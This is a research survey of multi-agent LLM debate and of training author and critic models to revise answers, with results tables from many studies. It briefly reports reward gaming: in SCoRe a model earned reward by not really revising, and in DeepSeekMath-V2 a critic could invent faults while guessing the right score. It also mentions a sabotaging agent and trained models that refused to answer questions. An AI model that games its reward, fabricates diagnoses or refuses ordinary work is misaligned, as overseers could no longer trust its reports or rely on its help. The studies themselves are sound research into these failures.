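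Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each agent answered alone, then twice read the others' reasoning and updated its answer. The researchers compared majority votes on the first and last answers for ten combinations of models on three benchmarks. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Several changes were under one point and could be noise, but others were large. A group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, so its last vote was wrong on at least 30% of the questions its first vote had got right.

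Individual agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence. Question difficulty may also contribute, because an agent is more likely to be the only one with the right answer on a hard question, and that answer may have been a guess. Promising a payoff for correct answers in the prompt did not solve the problem, and in many cases changes from right to wrong became more common. The standard prompt may have encouraged changes by presenting the other agents' reasoning as advice and requesting an updated answer.

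In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) found large gains on logic puzzles in which agents must work out whether each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. Teams, usually of three models, discussed one character at a time, and each agent could change its label for that character before the discussion moved on. The agents then voted on each character to decide the team's answer. The share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight.

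The starting scores make these gains look larger than they are. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the team's vote. The team votes on each character separately, which can combine labels from different solutions into one that fits no agent's reasoning. After the debate, the average agent solved 77.1%, a gain of 42 points, compared with 52 for the team's vote. Some of the average agent's gain may come from working through the puzzle a second time, one character after another. The study varies six features of the debate but has no control in which an agent reworks the puzzle this way alone.

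Agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. In a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute these low correction rates to pressure from the majority. But in a team of three, a wrong majority sometimes includes all three agents, so none has a correct critique to offer. The strength of the models mattered most, while changing the order of discussion, adding a second pass or showing agents one another's confidence made little difference. These results suggest that the main constraint is the author and the critic rather than the hand-off between them, at least when every agent can read everything.

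The voting rule can itself be a constraint. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, and they still fell short when the prompt named the most expert member. In ranking tasks where the researchers controlled who had the relevant information, naming the expert helped only modestly. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

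An expert that convinces no other agent has only one vote in four. Adopting the named expert's answer by rule would close the gap without changing any model, so the loss arises partly because the team doesn't adopt that answer. Such a rule is hard to use in practice, because Pappu and colleagues identified the expert for each benchmark question from the known results. The agents' habit of compromise also had a benefit, since performance hardly fell when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team.

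### How often complete systems lose a critique

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work. They assigned 44.2% to the design of the system, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to verification. (An earlier analysis of about 200 records put verification at 21.3%, the figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites.)

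The verification category combines three faults. Incorrect checks make up 9.1% of all failures, missing or incomplete checks 8.2%, and stopping too early 6.2%. Stopping too early may have nothing to do with a critic's judgement. The closest matches to a lost critique are in another category. Agents ignored another agent's input in 1.9% of failures and withheld information in 0.8%.

These figures suggest that lost critiques are rare, but like other counts of failures, they could be low because agents wrote few critiques to begin with. OpenAI's o1 model also assigned most of the labels, and it may have missed cases where a correct comment had no effect.

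Cemri and colleagues changed the agents' roles or workflow while keeping the same model, and task success rose by 9.4% and 15.6%. A system's organisation can therefore limit its accuracy. These changes affected more than how critiques reach the author agents, so the results don't show the effect of that step alone.

Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show why no single structure avoids both kinds of error. In one forecasting task, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the later stages of a sequential pipeline produced a confident forecast from an earlier stage's evidence without checking it.

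### Is the hand-off a third bottleneck?

The replacement test can include the hand-off between critic and author. An evaluator would keep both models, change only the rules for passing critiques to the author, and compare the gain with the gain from using a better critic or a better author.

Pipeline A, the invented example from earlier, had an uptake rate of 60%. Suppose its author would act on every correct critique it saw, but the system delivered only 60% of correct critiques and 60% of false alarms. Delivering all of them would correct 15.7 wrong drafts per 100 tasks instead of 9.4, but would also spoil 9 correct drafts instead of 5.4. Accuracy would rise from 64.0% to only 66.7%.

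With a perfect critic, there would be no false alarms, and the same change would raise accuracy from 76.8% to 88.0%. A poor hand-off therefore loses more accuracy when the critic is good. But forcing authors to act on every objection would work badly with the strict code reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study, which rejected about half of all correct code.

Suppose the real pipeline kept its reviewer and its success rate for changed answers, but matched the discussion in how often it changed wrong answers and how many correct answers it lost per false alarm. By a similar estimate, its net gain would rise from about 19 to 46 answers per 1,000 reviews. This assumes that the additional changes would succeed as often as the present ones, which is optimistic if the author currently changes an answer only when it has identified a likely fix.

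There is a strong case for treating the hand-off as a separate source of error, but a much weaker one for calling it the bottleneck. One model had uptake rates of 34% and 94% under different rules, so blaming the author for every unused critique would misjudge the model. But the only direct improvement to delivery gained about one point, and with Gemma 3 the system with far lower uptake was more accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, every critique went straight into the author's prompt, and many errors remained that better delivery could not have fixed.

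A cleaner test would use a saved set of drafts and critiques, including false alarms. The same author would receive each pair twice under the same submission rule, once with the critique in a separate field and once with it in the conversation. Differences in corrections and false reversals would then come from the delivery format. A second test could keep the format fixed and vary only whether the system must adopt the author's revised answer, to measure the effect of that requirement.

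## What training the author or the critic shows about the bottleneck

Training can serve as a partial replacement test. A researcher trains either the author or the critic, leaves the other unchanged, and measures how much final accuracy changes. Most such studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Which failures training reduces therefore depends on the reward.

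### Training a model to revise its own answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early success with a method called SCoRe. It trained Gemini models to answer a question, read a notice that there might be an error, and answer again. The model writes no critique between the two answers, so the training can improve its judgement, its revision or both.

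Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only a correct second answer. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which earned as much reward in training as real correction. SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this. The first rewards the second answer but penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the untrained model. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

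bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Fixing an answer earns an extra α, spoiling one costs α, and anything else earns no bonus. (With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right ones, which could in principle reward a bad start.)

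The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, and for Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| | MATH, untrained | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, untrained | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second answer correct | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Wrong to correct, share of all problems | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
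| Correct to wrong, share of all problems | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| ECR | 9.7% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 31.9% |
| EIR | 30.0% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

On MATH, revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from the trained model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, most of the difference, 7.3 of 9.2 points, came from extra corrections.

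Much of the gain on MATH didn't require training the model to revise. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model only to answer once, it scored 61.8% on its first answer and 59.4% after revising. That revised score is 18 points above the untrained model's final score, while SCoRe's is 23 points above it. The untrained model lost only 1 point when it revised with Self-Refine's prompts, so the wording of the notice probably caused some of the original drop in accuracy.

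Training a model to imitate good revisions worked less well. A model fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with correct ones gained 1.8 points from revision. When the training data also included examples in which the first answer was already right, the model's revisions neither corrected wrong answers nor spoiled right ones.

SCoRe did outperform independent sampling when both generated the same number of answers. With 32 answers per problem, sampling them all independently and voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making half of them revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

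### Training an author to weigh criticism

SCoRe always gave its model the same notice, whereas *ReCrit* varies the feedback so that its tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. After the model's first answer, *ReCrit* randomly chooses a template that opposes the answer, asks for a check without taking sides, or supports the answer. The templates contain no information about the question. Using only opposing or only supporting templates could teach the model to always change its answer or always keep it, respectively.

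The reward depends on whether the answer is right before and after revision: 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −1.0 for spoiling a right one. Keeping a right answer earns 1.6 points more than spoiling it, and fixing a wrong answer earns 1.1 more than leaving it wrong, so the weights favour caution.

On multiple-choice and other closed questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, training with ReCrit raised average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. With four other training methods, the smaller model scored between 39.1% and 41.7%. The next table shows the results of adding ReCrit's parts to the larger model one after another.

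| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | First answer correct | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Correct after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 45.9% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| The same, with adjusted weights | 46.6% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| The same, plus a finalisation model | 46.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

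Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections and false reversals almost equally. Scoring the change between the first and second answers had a different effect, which is odd because both rewards favour a right second answer for any given first answer. *ReCrit* attributes the difference to the more varied rewards that scoring the change gives across attempts at a question, which give the model more to learn from.

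The finalisation model in the last row is a separate model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. It acts as another judge, so the last row is not evidence about the author. It increased both corrections and false reversals. The improvement is 10.2 points with it and 7.6 without it.

Because the feedback is empty, ReCrit trains the author to check its own work, which is the critic's skill. The experiment doesn't measure how well the author would use a critique that identified the fault. Some of the gain may also come from a better second attempt, and a control without feedback would test this.

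In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on arguments that had content. Two small models debated trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives. One version learned only from cases of resisting a wrong answer, another only from cases of accepting a right one, and a third from an equal mix.

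In half of the test cases, a model with a correct answer received a wrong argument, and in the other half, a model with a wrong answer received a correct argument.

| Training | Mistral 7B: right answers kept | Mistral 7B: wrong answers corrected | Llama 3.1 70B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong answers corrected | Llama 3.1 70B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
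| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The tradeoff is clearest in Mistral. Training it only to resist preserved 39 points' worth of correct answers but lost 43 points' worth of corrections. The 70B model got worse at both, apparently because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Only the balanced mix improved the 70B model at both.

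Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the probabilities a balanced 8B model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict, 96% of the time, whether it would switch. Training had apparently taught it to compare how plausible the two answers were. Bui's written record, which needs no training, also gives weight to the author's own estimate. Neither method can help much when that estimate is wrong.

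Balanced training helped much less in team discussions than in the test above, where the gain was 16.6 points. When the 70B model discussed trivia questions with an untrained 8B partner, the training raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. The test contains only disagreements in which one side is right. In an ordinary discussion, the two models often agree or are both wrong, and in those cases skill at settling disputes makes no difference.

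### Training a critic by what the author does next

A critique is hard to score directly, so Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, scored the revision it led to. Their method, CTRL, gives the critic model a reward of 1 if the author model's revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The author is a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, and the critic starts as another copy.

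The training again has two stages. In the first, the critic learns to imitate critiques written by a model that saw how the draft did on the tests. In the second, the critic writes several critiques of the same draft, the author revises once for each, and the critic learns from the critiques whose revisions did better than the group's average. After training, the critic sees no test results.

The table shows one round of critique on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The author's first drafts solved 7.88% of them.

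| Critic | Wrong to correct, share of all problems | Correct to wrong, share of all problems | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| CTRL, both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 3.88% | 0% | 11.76% |

This is close to a replacement test because the author and its drafts stayed the same. Training the critic added 3.4 points, 2.4 from extra corrections and 1.0 from fewer false reversals. The trained critic led to slightly fewer corrections than GPT-4o, a stronger general model, but the overall result was better because it spoiled fewer correct programs. After five rounds, accuracy reached 16.24% with the trained critic and 9.21% with the untrained one.

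The last row suggests a limit to how much a better verdict can help. A critic that knew the test results never caused the loss of a correct program, but the author still fixed only about 4% of its wrong drafts. Either the critic's explanations were poor or the author could not act on them, and Xie and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which.

With GPT-4o as the author, the trained critic raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while the untrained critic slightly lowered it. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

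CTRL also gives the same reward to a critique that explains a fault and one that dictates a new solution, provided the tests pass. Revisions resembled the draft less after the trained critic's comments than after self-critique (average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48). Xie and colleagues interpret this as willingness to recommend larger repairs. It could also mean that the critic has become a better programmer and is passing on its own approach, in which case it has partly taken over the author's job.

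### Checking whether the reported faults exist

A reward can also fail to penalize a wrong diagnosis. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The first version of the reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the critic's score and a human expert's. The critic could therefore get the full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed.

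To prevent this, they trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's reward became a product:

critic's reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the reported faults

The reward is zero if any of its factors is zero. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic scored the proofs as accurately as before. Because detection did not change, this is clearer evidence of improved diagnosis than CTRL's result. However, the same kind of judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques that such a judge rates highly.

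Shao and colleagues then trained the author to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. An author that writes a worthless proof can receive a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Before this training, the author tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws, although it could improve them once it had the critic's comments. This supports the view that judging was the weaker skill.

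The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The author's contribution to these results cannot be separated from the critic's, because the author began as a copy of the trained critic, later critics began from a model trained in both roles, and a single model did both jobs in the final tests.

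### Training both roles together

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, argue that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the author improves, because the author starts to make different mistakes. Their method, ECHO, updates both. The author attempts a task and receives a score *s*₀ between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the author makes a new attempt with each. The author's reward is the new score *s*₁, and the critic's is:

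ln[(1.1 − *s*₀) / (1.1 − *s*₁)]

This reward is larger for improvements to scores that are already high. The critic receives 0.05 for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for raising one from 0.90 to 0.95.

The researchers included a control in which the author tried again without a critique. Late in training on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, retrying with a critique gained 7.54 points over the first attempt, while retrying without one gained 0.23. The corresponding gains on SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, were 3.78 and 0.34.

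These gaps are large, but the critic had the official score and the scoring rules, and the author in the control had neither. Some of the benefit may come from that information rather than from the critic's skill. A control in which the author received only its score would help separate these two effects.

The author and the critic also both changed during training. Another model judged that the author's new attempts on WebShop addressed the critic's point 75% of the time early in training and 95% late in training. Over the same period, the share of critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The larger late gain could reflect better critiques, better use of them by the author, or both.

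The paper's other comparisons come closer to separating the roles of author and critic. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score across WebShop, SciWorld, household tasks and questions that require searching.

| Trained role | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7.8 |
| Critic only, using an earlier method called RCO | 20.2 |
| Author only | 70.6 |
| Author, with a critic that stays fixed | 69.5 |
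| Author and critic (ECHO) | 77.9 |

Training the author gained 62.8 points and training the critic gained 12.4, but this gap may overstate how much the author is the bottleneck. The untrained model could hardly do these tasks, scoring 0.3 on the household ones. Training the author taught it to act in each environment, which improved its first attempts, whereas the replacement test holds first attempts fixed. The critic-only method also differed from ECHO in more than the role it trained, and Li and colleagues did not match the resources the two methods used.

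The comparison between the last two rows is more reliable. When the author was trained, training the critic too scored 8.3 points higher than keeping the critic fixed. The fixed critic was no better on average than no critic.

### Why a gain does not identify the bottleneck

No published study appears to have trained the author and the critic separately on the same task with the same amount of training. The closest is *ACC-Collab* (2024), which trained the two together and then tested each with an untrained partner. The trained author did better on average than the trained critic, and the two trained models did best together. This result favours training the author, but the comparison separated each model from the partner it had trained with.

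Without such a comparison, a gain from training one role shows only that the role had room to improve. In pipeline A, for example, halving the critic's false alarms adds 2.7 points even though the author is the bottleneck. Even training both roles with equal resources would not identify the bottleneck, because one role may be easier to train. Program tests give a critic like CTRL's a reliable reward that is easy to compute, but this does not show how much the author could have gained from training.

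Either the critic or the author can prevent a false reversal that follows a false alarm, the critic by not raising the alarm and the author by not acting on it. A gain that comes mainly from preventing these reversals, like CTRL's advantage over GPT-4o, is therefore weak evidence about which role was the bottleneck.

The gain from training the author or the critic also depends on the one left untrained. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (2024), a model that revised school mathematics answers kept improving with more training examples when a strong critic decided which answers to revise. With a weak critic, the benefit levelled off.

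Training two agents together can improve results far more than training each one separately would suggest. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained a tool-using agent and a coding agent on a planning task that the base model solved 5% of the time. The pair solved it 16% of the time when trained separately and then combined, and 96% when trained together. These agents were not an author and a critic, but a critic trained jointly with an author could likewise learn to write comments that only that author can use.

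Comparing the trained role with a perfect one can be more informative. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) made this comparison for a verifier that guided a model as it wrote test cases for code. The trained verifier helped almost as much as one that was always right, so training the verifier further could add little, and the paper conjectures that the generator was the bottleneck. The verifier wrote no critiques, but the same reasoning would apply to a critic.

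Training a critic can also improve the author if the two share a model. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own mistakes, using either an expert model's correction or its explanation of what was wrong. They tested the agents without a critic. For the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, success on WebShop rose from 24.3% to 37.1% after training on corrections and to 54.8% after training on explanations. Explanations led to better results than corrections in all eight combinations of model and task. In *PAG* (2025), training a model only to verify solutions likewise improved its first answers. If the same model then revised its work, an observer could credit better criticism for a gain that came from better solving.

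A critic can also influence what the author learns in training. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Revising with these critiques raised Phi-4's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%. The researchers then trained a copy of Phi-4 to behave as if it had read the useful critiques, and it scored 68.7% without a critic. Although this training changed only the author, much of what the author learned came from the critic.
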